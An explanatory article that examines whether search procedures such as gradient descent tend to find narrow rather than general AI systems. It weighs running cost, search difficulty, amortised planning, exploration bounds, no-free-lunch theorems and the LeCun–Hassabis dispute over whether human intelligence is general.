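# Is General Intelligence Hard to Find? Search Difficulty in General and Narrow AI Systems

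## What it means for an intelligent system to be hard to find

A *narrow system*, such as a program that only plays chess, does one task or a small fixed set of tasks, and cannot take on others until someone rebuilds or retrains it. A *general system* does or learns many different tasks, including some that nobody built or trained it for. People are general, at least by comparison. Engineers find most of today's capable AI systems through a search, in which a computer tries or adjusts a great many candidate systems and keeps what scores well. General intelligence is hard to find if general systems are rare among the candidates that score well, or lie where the search seldom goes. In that case, training on tasks could produce one good narrow system after another without producing a general one.

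### Search

*Search*, or optimisation, is any process that generates or adjusts candidate systems and keeps those that score better. It needs a space of candidates, a score, and a procedure for moving through the space.

Take the training of a neural network. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Each complete setting of the parameters is one candidate. The score is the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs fall from the wanted ones on a set of examples, so lower is better. The usual procedure is gradient descent. It starts from a random setting θ, works out for every parameter which way a small nudge would lower the loss L, and moves all of them a little in that direction:

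θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times.

Natural selection is a search too. Its candidates are genomes, and the score is how many surviving offspring an organism leaves. *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence* (Torres Montoya, 2018) describes it as testing many solutions at once through small changes in each new generation, with DNA as the memory passed to the next. Natural selection has no slope to follow, since a mutation arises before its effect on survival shows, and nobody specified the score. But in both searches the score depends on what a candidate does, and how the candidate does it matters only where that affects the score.

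### Narrow, general, and cognitive architecture

Generality is a matter of degree. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) treats it as a spectrum and ties it to a range of tasks. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play, is near the narrow end because it could only play a version of the game with 16 of its more than 100 characters. People also have limits. They are almost optimal at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

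A system's *cognitive architecture* is the arrangement of memory, learning, prediction and planning that turns its inputs into actions. The term once meant something that people designed. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) reviewed 84 such designs in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* and found that most surveys define an architecture as a blueprint for intelligence. ACT-R and Soar are two of the most prominent. According to Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, ACT-R is mainly meant to model human behaviour, and Soar is mainly meant to build general AI agents. Soar holds its know-how as if-then rules. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) explains that in each cycle, Soar checks the rules' conditions against a working memory and applies the rule that matches best.

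Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their review, saying it offered no unified framework. That choice is harder to defend now, because training turns out to organise networks in ways that nobody specified. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) examined six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and estimated which 0.1% of the neurons mattered most for each of 46 tasks. Tasks from the same domain (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning or physical reasoning) shared 12.9% of those neurons on average, while tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. Disrupting the neurons for one task cut accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks outside it. GPT-2, an old model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a split between language and everything else. People designed the kind of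 network these models use, but training produced the division of labour. A search can therefore find a cognitive architecture that no engineer designed.

### Three costs

*Running computation* is the computation a finished system uses each time it does the task. *Search difficulty* is the computation, data and trials that a given search needs to find a system that meets a stated standard. Moving the system to a new task also takes resources. These three requirements can differ, as they do in chess, but they are easy to confuse because a system that is undemanding in one respect tends to look undemanding in all of them.

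A program can play chess perfectly in positions with seven pieces or fewer by looking up positions in a stored table. The table gives the result of each position under best play, so choosing a move takes a few reads from a disk. Producing the table took far more computation, because programs had to work backwards from checkmate through about 424 trillion seven-piece positions. Even the compact version fills 18.4 terabytes. The table is also useless for anything else, and if the rules for how the knight moves changed, someone would have to compute the whole table again.

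A program for the full game does more arithmetic per move than the table and makes mistakes, but it can play positions that no table lists. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) puts one network trained on chess at about 2630 Elo, stronger than roughly 90% of human grandmasters. (Elo is the rating scale of competitive chess. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 10 points in 11 games.) Such a program does not transfer well to other tasks. Chollet says that neither Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, nor the knowledge behind it carried over to anything except similar board games.

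A person who learns chess plays slowly, needs years to get good, and never plays as well as a lookup table of the best moves would. But the same person can pick up a new card game in an evening. How hard that person was to find depends on whether we count only the chess lessons or also the evolution of a brain that can learn from them.

General language models resemble the person here. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models of February 2026 on chess, two-player poker and the social deduction game Werewolf, without extra training. Moving a model from one game to the next took little more than new written instructions, but the models did not always play well. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first at chess but lost money at poker, and the weaker models made more illegal moves as their chess games went on. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the general model o3, on its low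 reasoning setting, reached only 758 Elo against chess engines, nearly 1,900 points below the chess network. The size of this gap is inexact because the two ratings come from different set-ups, and stronger general models have appeared since, but the difference in set-up alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

A search can also reduce the computation a system needs later. When Soar's rules don't settle which step to take, the program opens a smaller problem to resolve the choice. It then compiles the answer into a new rule, which applies at once the next time the situation comes up. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) calls this process "chunking". Soar then needs less computation, but only for that kind of situation. Torres Montoya sees general intelligence in much the same way, as the thing that discovers narrow, efficient solutions.

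### Hard for which search?

How hard something is to find depends on the search procedure and the feedback available to it, as well as on the target. Imagine a box with 100 on-off switches that opens for exactly one setting. If the only feedback is whether the box opens, random guessing needs about 10³⁰ tries. If a dial shows how many switches are right, anyone can open the same box in about a hundred tries by flipping one switch at a time and keeping each flip that raises the count. Gradient descent also depends on a score that gives partial credit, which is why it can find settings of a billion parameters that no feasible amount of random guessing would hit.

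The starting point matters as well. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often a small random change ε to a network's parameters θ raises its score s on a task by at least some margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Gan and Isola call the fraction of random changes to a network's weights that solve a task the solution density. If it equals p, random guessing needs about 1/p tries on average. Around an untrained network the density is tiny, and they compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack. Around a large pretrained model, one already trained to predict a huge body of text, it is high enough for guessing to work. They made 2,000 random changes to a model with 7 billion parameters, kept the 50 that did best on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, and combined their answers by vote. This took 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 chips and reached 70% accuracy.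 From untrained weights, the same method stayed near zero at every model size, and it failed to improve GPT-2. Guessing worked on the larger model only after gradient descent had done the difficult part of the search during pretraining.

How hard a system is to find also depends on what counts as success. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this kind of guessing substantially raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model. But 19.0 points of the final accuracy came from problems that the original model had answered correctly in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems that it had got wrong. Grading that ignored format would have shown a smaller gain. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 random changes per model and found improved versions on GSM8K in 12 of 18 models. It found none in any model for the three behaviours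 that only the narrowest regions of parameter settings produce. Requiring generality also makes the search harder. The random changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, so a change that helps on all seven tasks that Gan and Isola compared must be rarer than one that helps on a single task.

Two searches that meet the same standard can find different systems. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified problem in which a network must recover a hidden grid of numbers from fewer measurements than the grid has entries. Many grids fit the measurements, but only some also predict the unseen measurements correctly. They compared gradient descent with guess-and-check, which draws random weights until some fit. They proved that as the network gets wider, guess-and-check eventually does no better on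 unseen measurements than a single random draw that ignores the data. In the simplest version of the problem, guess-and-check improves as the network gets deeper, until it is perfect. In their experiments, gradient descent did well throughout. They report that earlier experiments on ordinary networks disagree about whether guessing can match gradient descent, so the result may not carry over. It does show that when several solutions fit the data, the one found depends on the learner. A learner's built-in preference among solutions that fit the same data is its *inductive bias*.

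### The argument

One argument that general intelligence is hard to find is that search on fixed tasks favors narrow systems. A narrow system can do a fixed task with less computation than a general one because it leaves out much that the task does not need. Torres Montoya makes the same claim, provided that conditions stay within a certain scope. Since search keeps the systems that perform best, it returns narrow systems and rarely finds general ones. Chollet draws a similar conclusion from the history of chess programs. People use planning, memory and several kinds of learning to play chess, and researchers once assumed that a machine would need all of them, but it needed none. He expects any process that works towards a fixed objective to take whatever shortcuts are available.

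The argument goes from how much computation a system uses when it runs to how hard the system is to find, but the second does not follow automatically from the first. A search favours systems that use less computation only if something in the search penalises computation. The usual training loss does not do so directly. Han and colleagues point out that nothing in it penalises a language model for the number of neurons active on a given input.

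The words "fixed task" also matter a great deal. A system is shaped by its *training distribution*, the range of examples or tasks it trains on and how often each appears. A chess network trains on chess positions, while a language model trains on an enormous and mixed body of text. The search that produced the models that moved between chess, poker and Werewolf on written instructions began with such text.

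Theorists often measure how large or complicated a target is by its *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object or behaviour. This length doesn't measure how much computation the program needs. The 18.4-terabyte chess table has a short description because a modest program that works backwards from checkmate will produce all of it, given enough time. Perfect play from the opening position also has a short description, since a program can simply try every line to the end, but no computer could finish running it.

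## Why a general system pays more for a fixed task

The argument that training favours narrow systems depends on the claim that a general system takes more computation to run. In a weak form, this is true by definition. Anyone can use a general system for just one task, so the least computation needed for that task can't exceed the least needed for a general system. It is harder to say how big the gap is and where it comes from, because some of the extra computation is avoidable.

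### Knowledge the task never uses

A general system has to hold information for tasks that may never come up. Torres Montoya counts this as part of the burden of general intelligence and compares it to school, where pupils learn much that they never use.

In a neural network, knowledge takes up parameters. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to memorise two made-up phone books of 80,000 entries each in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*. With enough training, two networks that learned one book each got every number right. When the books had no entries in common, a single network trained on both throughout got almost nothing right, because the two books together exceeded its capacity. When the books were identical, shared training worked better.

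With ordinary text too, a small language model can't fit a broad collection as well as a large one can, so it performs well only within a limited scope. *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared a model of 126 million parameters with one of 771 million. The larger model took about four times as much processor time to run on the same amount of text.

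But a system can store knowledge without using all of it on every input. Grangier and colleagues also built a collection of small networks, one for each cluster of topics. The collection had 2,016 million parameters in total, but processing any given text used only 126 million of them. In a design like this, unused knowledge takes up memory but adds almost no arithmetic beyond the little needed to pick the right network.

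### Working out what a specialist has stored

A *policy* is a rule that maps a situation directly to an action. A planner uses a model of the world to predict where each action would lead, then picks the action with the best result. If there are 10 options at every move and the planner looks 5 moves ahead, it has to evaluate 10⁵ = 100,000 positions to make one decision, while a learned policy makes one evaluation. Looking one move further raises the number to a million.

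Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), calls planning "direct" and the learned policy "amortised", as in spreading the cost of a purchase over many years. The work of collecting a large set of solved cases and training a network on them is done once, and each later use takes little computation. The more often the task comes up, the smaller each use's share of that initial work.

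This upfront computation can be very large. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate Stockfish, a leading chess engine that plans. Stockfish scored 15.3 billion moves for the training set, which would take one copy of the program 8,864 days. At the same settings, Stockfish could have chosen about half a billion moves in that time. So even if training and running the network took no computation, it would have to play at least half a billion moves to save as much computation as the scoring used. The network also played worse, at 2299 Elo against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that it imitated.

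The extra computation used for planning improves play even in narrow chess programs. Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, with and without planning. Its policy network alone reached 2292 Elo, and adding 400 simulated lines of play per move raised that to 2858. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's program, the same change raised the rating from 1777 to 2470. The extra computation is therefore needed for playing chess well as much as for generality.

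Still, Ivan Vendrov argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that training should avoid planning where possible. "Inner search" means that a trained system compares many candidate actions before it chooses one. Vendrov argues that gradient descent selects for the best use of a fixed computing budget, say 50 steps in a row with up to 100 million multiplications in each, and that any computation used for planning is unavailable for a better policy. He is responding to the common argument that training will favor a planner because it is a short program, in which a few lines can replace a huge list of good moves. Except in places with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, he expects training to produce a bundle of *heuristics*, or rules of thumb that usually work.

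John Wentworth objected in the comments that Vendrov was describing brute force. People who solve hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies and directly examine few complete solutions. Good planners also have shortcuts that work for many goals. For example, a program in a maze can ignore the walls at first and try the directions that reduce its straight-line distance to the exit, wherever the exit is. Vendrov agreed that people evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, but would not call that search. They therefore disagree partly about what "search" means and partly about whether general shortcuts can become as efficient as habits tuned to one task, and neither offers a measurement.

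Many systems combine the two. If a learned policy cuts the 10 options in the example to the 3 most promising, the planner needs 3⁵ = 243 evaluations instead of 100,000. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an essay on when trained systems learn to optimise, predicts tuned heuristics wherever developers spend far more computation on training a system than on running it, but names chess, Go and shogi as games where tuned heuristics are not enough. Outside board games, Fujimoto, D’Oro and colleagues (2025) report that methods which learn a model of the environment do well across many benchmarks but are complex and slow to run.

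### Accepting any goal

A system built for one goal can have that goal fixed in its design, but a system that must accept any goal needs a way to take the goal as an input. No part of the general system can depend too heavily on which goal it will be given.

Millidge argues in a later forum post, *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), that this flexibility takes a lot of resources. The most flexible agent has a world model that predicts what actions lead to, a reward function that ranks the outcomes, and a planner that uses both. Its owner can swap the reward function and the agent will pursue the new goal. Much of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, doesn't separate these parts as cleanly. The network learns which actions earned reward, so a policy learned for reward A may be very bad for reward B.

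A warehouse robot trained only for speed may learn nothing about which routes drain the battery, since that never affected its reward. If the owner later wanted to save power, the robot would then have to train again. Millidge argues that people build such agents anyway because they need far fewer resources to run, which makes them worthwhile for one task or a few similar ones. He connects this trade-off to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner beats all others across every possible problem.

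The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Several readers objected that the thesis is about what is possible, not how many resources it takes. Millidge accepted that the name was a poor fit and suggested "well factoredness". Another reader made the more useful point that large models trained on human text can pursue any goal that is plausible given that text. This range is much smaller than all possible goals, and supporting it should take far fewer resources.

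The mathematics of exploration supports this reader. Imagine an agent that explores an environment with X states and A possible actions, in episodes of H steps, and learns only afterwards what the reward is. It should then be able to act within ε of the best possible result. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes it needs is:

- for one reward: H³XA/ε²
- for every possible reward: H³X²A/ε²

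Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that no method can do better than the second figure. With 1,000 states, preparing for every goal takes about 1,000 times as much exploration as preparing for one. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that preparing for a limited list of goals takes far less, about as much as for a single goal. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that preparing for M goals unavoidably adds a factor of log M, which is about 7 for a thousand goals. These results cover environments small enough to list every state, and they measure exploration, so they concern the effort of finding a system and not the effort of running it.

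In experiments, agents built to take any reward lose performance on individual tasks. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) found that a few tens of episodes of practice on one task improved such agents by 10–40%. Some of the loss comes from how a reward is translated into the agent's internal code. The usual method matches the reward as closely as possible across all states, which *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains doesn't guarantee the best policy for that reward. Training for too many goals also lowers performance. Training goals are usually drawn evenly from all the possible ones, and *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) reports that drawing them from a more realistic range raised performance by 20% on average.

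A system that accepts more goals also has to know more about the world. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) asked how wrong a world model can be and still give the right answers for the policies and value functions an agent will use. (A value function gives the expected reward from each state.) In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a full model has 39,600 numbers to get right. If the model has to work for 4 sufficiently different policies and 50 value functions, their result shows that it can still vary along at most 20,000 dimensions. With 100 value functions, the model has to be perfect.

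Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then anyone who can watch its choices can work out the probability P that an action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

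√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.05 when n is 201. An agent that only pursues immediate outcomes need not contain such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect choices by this agent give no information about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the first result to agents that can't see everything around them.

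So a general agent must learn how its environment works. But the theorem is about the information in the agent, and doesn't require a separate world model or a planner that consults one at every step. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a policy can contain a model implicitly. Millidge's fully separated agent is one way to be general, and probably the one that takes the most compute to run.

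### Compromise between tasks

Tasks can also interfere with each other. Suppose a system has one adjustable number x, and its losses on two tasks are (x − a)² and (x − b)². A separate system for each task could reach zero loss, with x set to a for the first and b for the second. A shared system has its lowest average loss when x is halfway between a and b, where its loss on each task is (a − b)²/4. Something similar may explain Gan and Isola's finding that random changes that helped a model on one task tended to hurt it on others.

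A bigger network can avoid the compromise by detecting which task it faces and using different parameters for each, but this requires more capacity.

Tasks can also help each other. Seto and colleagues point out that every specialist needs grammar, so a training step that improves grammar benefits all of them. After the models split, a step on chemistry vocabulary benefits one specialist and doesn't have to suit the others. They divided web text into 16 topics and found that training one shared model throughout worked best with a small training budget. With the largest budgets, a shared model needed up to 50 times as much data to match a set of specialists that had split off at the best time.

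### A cost model

Suppose someone needs k different tasks done, N times each. Finding a general system costs G, and running it costs g each time. Finding a specialist for one task costs S, and running it costs s each time. The totals are:

- general: G + kNg
- narrow: k(S + Ns)

Take G = 1000, S = 100, g = 1 and s = 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative. With one task, the general system costs 1000 + N and the specialist 100 + 0.1N, so the specialist always wins. With 100 tasks, the totals are 1000 + 100N and 10,000 + 10N, and the general system is cheaper as long as N is below 100. In general it wins when

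N < (S − G/k) / (g − s)

| Number of tasks (k) | The general system is cheaper if each task comes up |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | never |
| 20 | fewer than 56 times |
| 100 | fewer than 100 times |
| 1,000 | fewer than 110 times |
| any number | at most 111 times |

The last row shows that once each task comes up more than 111 times, a separate specialist for each uses fewer resources than a general system, however many tasks there are. In this model, a general system is the better choice when there are many tasks and each comes up rarely.

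The model assumes that moving the general system to a new task adds nothing to its total. If each move adds t, the general total becomes G + k(t + Ng), which is never the lower total once t is as large as S. The model also assumes that both kinds of system do the task equally well and that every specialist starts from scratch.

In practice, specialist models are often not trained from scratch. Grangier and colleagues compared two ways of producing small models of the same size. One allowed up to 130 processor-hours to train a separate model for each domain. The other allowed up to 650 hours of shared training, then at most half an hour per domain. The shared route takes less processor time for six or more domains, although the separately trained models predicted text somewhat better. Seto and colleagues also calculate total training this way, as D + K × D′, where D is the shared training,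 K the number of domains and D′ the extra training for each. Broad training can therefore reduce the computation needed to produce narrow systems, which complicates any argument that treats broad training and narrow systems as opposites.

### Where the claim stops holding

This assumes that the task stays the same. If it changes every 50 uses and goes through 100 versions, it counts as 100 tasks with N = 50 in the cost model, even though the people involved would call it one task. The general system then costs 6,000 and the specialists cost 10,500. The real difference is smaller if a small change needs only a little retraining, and larger if the specialist's errors go unnoticed for a while.

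Some tasks also contain other tasks. A coding assistant has to understand what its user wants, and the user may describe a payroll system, a card game or a chemistry experiment in ordinary, sometimes muddled language. Most of what a general model knows is therefore useful for this seemingly narrow task, and a specialist without that knowledge would need fewer resources but perform worse. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. To choose well, it has to judge its chances of repairing the machine and of finding an engineer, so it needs to know about more than machines.

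A general system can also build a narrow one to do a task. Torres Montoya gives the example of someone learning a new movement, who has to think about it at first but does it without thinking after enough practice. Millidge similarly describes people as planning when a problem is new and difficult and relying on habit when it is familiar. A language model that has to sort 50,000 invoices by date can write and run a short program instead of reading them one at a time.

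The total changes a lot if the general system writes a program for each task. Each use of the program takes the same resources as a use of a specialist, so if writing it takes w, the total becomes G + k(w + Ns). Let w be 10, the same as using the general system ten times. Writing a program then takes fewer resources than doing the task directly from the twelfth use onwards, and fewer than separate specialists whenever there are at least 12 tasks, however often each one comes up. The limit of 111 uses no longer applies. With 100 tasks done 1,000 times each, the total is 101,000 if the general system does everything itself, 20,000 with specialists, and 12,000 if the general system writes its own programs.

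Making a tool for the task only helps when the tool is easy to make. Sorting invoices takes a few lines of code, but recognising faces takes a trained network. A general system that has to collect the data and train that network itself needs nearly as much effort as anyone else would, so w is close to S. Training a smaller network to imitate the general system doesn't always reduce the effort either. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that with enough computation or data for the small network, training it directly gives better results than having it imitate a larger one.

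## Proofs that no learner can be general, and what they assume

A general system needs extra computation, but that alone would not stop a search from finding one. Some researchers cite mathematical proofs to argue that no learner can be good at everything, or that no feasible amount of training can produce a system that behaves like a person. Most of the mathematics is sound, but each proof assumes something about which problems a learner will face, and its implications for general intelligence depend on that assumption.

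### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem about search. They showed that any two search procedures that never try the same candidate twice do equally well on average, if every possible way of scoring the candidates counts equally. Wolpert had published a similar theorem about learning from examples a year earlier. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) states the learning theorem for problems with yes-or-no answers, where every learner averages 50% accuracy, over all possible problems, on examples it has not seen.

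For example, suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, each labelled 0 or 1, which makes 2³ = 8 possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess C's label. One learner always guesses that C has the same label as B, and another always guesses the opposite.

| Labels of A and B | Label of C | Guess if C should match B | Guess if C should differ from B |
|---|---|---|---|
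| 0, 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row covers two labellings, and any guess about C is right for exactly one of them. If all eight labellings are equally likely, the labels of A and B carry no information about the label of C, so every learner, including these two, is right half the time.

The same eight cases illustrate the theorem about search. Here A, B and C are candidates, and the labels are their scores. The first candidate a search tries scores 1 in four of the eight cases, whichever candidate that is. After two tries, any search has found a candidate that scores 1 in six of the cases, and after three tries, in seven. Using the last score to choose the next candidate doesn't change these counts.

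The result changes when some labellings are more likely than others. Suppose 000 and 111 have a probability of 35% each and the other six have 5% each. The learner that predicts C will match B is now right 80% of the time, and the other is right 20% of the time. The learners are the same as before, but the first one's inductive bias suits the new odds.

Another version of the theorem, from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, does not use averages. For every learner, there is some task that it will probably do badly and another learner does perfectly. So no learner can succeed at everything, but the task a given learner fails at may never come up in practice.

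Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, explains that if every possible output of a problem is equally likely, no method beats any other on average, and the idea of a generally intelligent system makes no sense. But one can also think of problems as programs. There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all have the same probability, and theorists usually give shorter ones a higher probability. Some agents can then be better than others in general, although the theory guarantees only a weak kind of optimality.

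Psychology offers some evidence about which picture fits the tasks people face. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman found that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on the rest. That could not happen if everyone had the same total score over the tests, as the no-free-lunch condition would require, because anyone ahead on some tests would be behind on others. So the tests, at least, have something in common that a person can be good at. But psychologists choose the tests, which cover a small part of what people do.

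Spearman also found that the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a group of low ability but only 0.47 in a group of normal ability, as if ability became more specialised as it grew. Hernández-Orallo looked for the same pattern in programs from a 2015 video-game competition and in simple agents acting in small artificial worlds. Neither case showed the pattern or gave clear support for the opposite one.

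### Most possible problems are noise

Goldblum and colleagues replied to the no-free-lunch argument in work from 2023 and 2024. Averaging over all possible data sets, they point out, mostly means averaging over noise. If x is a random string of n bits and K(x) is its description length, the chance of shortening it by k bits or more is tiny:

P[K(x) ≤ n − k] ≤ 2¹⁻ᵏ

For k = 21 that is less than one in a million, even if the string is a billion bits long. They also use this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. When labels are random and the data set is large enough, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing.

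By contrast, the labels in real data sets can often be compressed, and a trained network can be used to show this. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer on each of a million yes-or-no questions. Someone who has the network and the questions can then record all the answers exactly in about 152,000 bits instead of a million, or about 0.15 bits per answer. If the network fits into fewer than the remaining 848,000 bits, the answers are compressible. Goldblum and colleagues did this calculation for tables of data from many fields and for two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The labels shrank well below their original size in most of the tables and in both photograph collections, which would almost never happen with random labels.

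They then asked whether networks prefer simple patterns, and whether the preference extends beyond the data that a network's designers had in mind. In one experiment they took tables about things like airline delays and clicks on web links, turned every column into a pixel, and gave the result to networks designed for photographs. There was nothing to see in these pictures. The networks learned the tables anyway, and a standard bound accounted for most of how well they did on new cases:

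error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is roughly the length in bits of the compressed network, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. With a million examples and δ = 0.01, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits can do at most 5.9 percentage points worse on new data than in training. If it compresses only to a million bits, the bound rises to 59 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

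The other experiments used language models. Goldblum and colleagues wrote a small language for number sequences that let them measure each sequence's complexity. GPT-3, a model from 2020, gave simple sequences exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. Untrained networks of the same kind, with random parameters, also gave simple sequences higher probability, so at least part of the bias exists before training.

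Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program can pick a suitable learner for each problem, although people often take the no-free-lunch theorems to mean that an expert must do it. The program trains many models and keeps the one that does best on examples held back from training. By a bound of the same form, if it picks the best of 1,000 models on 10,000 held-back examples, we can be 99% sure that the model's true error is at most 2.4 percentage points higher than its measured error. The history of the field also supports their argument. Neural networks replaced separate hand-designed methods for images and for text, and one kind of network, the transformer, can now handle both.

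This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that each domain needs its own learning method, but it is weaker evidence about general systems. The network trained on airline delays predicts only airline delays. One general training method can produce many narrow systems, as the argument for narrow systems predicts.

### Which simplicity?

Wilson (2025), who also worked on the earlier paper, develops the idea in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He recommends what he calls a soft inductive bias, in which the designer lets the learner consider a very wide range of solutions but gives it a mild preference for the simpler ones that fit the data. In the example with three inputs, a hard bias would rule out every labelling except 000 and 111, while a soft bias would favour those two but allow 010 once the data showed it.

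*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical paper, is more cautious. It argues that a preference for simplicity of this kind is a substantive assumption about which models are good, not a neutral principle of reasoning that works whatever the world is like. The choice of programming language is part of that assumption. In a language with a one-letter command that prints *Hamlet*, the whole play has a very short description. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them, but on a small data set that amount can decide which answer is simplest.

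*Solomonoff induction* (2026) goes further. The title refers to a scheme that some theorists regard as an ideal for all learning. It makes predictions using every program that fits the data, giving shorter programs more weight. Every predictor favours simplicity under some measure of length, so saying that a learner favours simplicity means little until someone specifies the measure. Once they do, the learner has restrictive assumptions like any other. The paper applies this argument to deep neural networks as well.

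*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that a learner needs a preference among biases to learn the right bias from experience, and that neither experience nor evolution can supply that preference from nothing. The paper also accepts that animals and machines often learn well. If so, their biases must fit the world reasonably closely. How closely they fit depends on what the actual world is like, so a theorem about all possible worlds can't settle it.

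### Is human intelligence general?

The argument reached a wider public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly by a computer's standards because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

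Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around what it is learning, as the no-free-lunch argument says. But he thought generality was about what an architecture could learn in theory. He holds that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He thinks such an architecture could in theory learn anything computable, if it also had enough data. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that people had invented the game with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

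Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and take Hassabis to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task. They deny that people have either. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, they argue that its limited memory, time and attention let it deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say people don't notice this because they can't see their own blind spots.

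The share of all functions that a system can represent is certainly tiny. A rule that answers yes or no on the basis of 50 yes-or-no facts has to cover 2⁵⁰ possible situations, about 1.1 quadrillion, so writing down an arbitrary rule takes that many bits. A terabyte of memory would hold less than 1% of one such rule. But nearly all of these rules are patternless tables of answers that nobody would want to learn, while the rule "answer yes if most of the facts are true" fits on one line. Measuring generality by the share of functions a system can represent gives every function equal weight, as the no-free-lunch theorems do.

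Hassabis's standard also has a weakness, because even a very simple computer counts as an approximate Turing machine, and nobody thinks such a computer is intelligent. A machine that can run any program may still be unable to find the right one, and the time and data that Hassabis allows for learning could be enormous. Nothing about Turing machines shows that a general learner would learn quickly or be easy to build.

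The dispute over chess is partly about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, is good only by human standards, since writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. They add that some animals find their way by echolocation, which people can't do well. These are fair examples of human limits, but they don't show how many different things Carlsen could have learned instead of chess, which is usually what someone means by calling people general.

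### Finite resources and many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the no-free-lunch theorem as a claim about resources. If a learner divides a finite amount of energy E among k tasks, the energy for each task, E/k, goes to zero as k grows, so a learner that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. Wolpert and Macready proved something different, that every learner has the same average performance even if it has unlimited energy.

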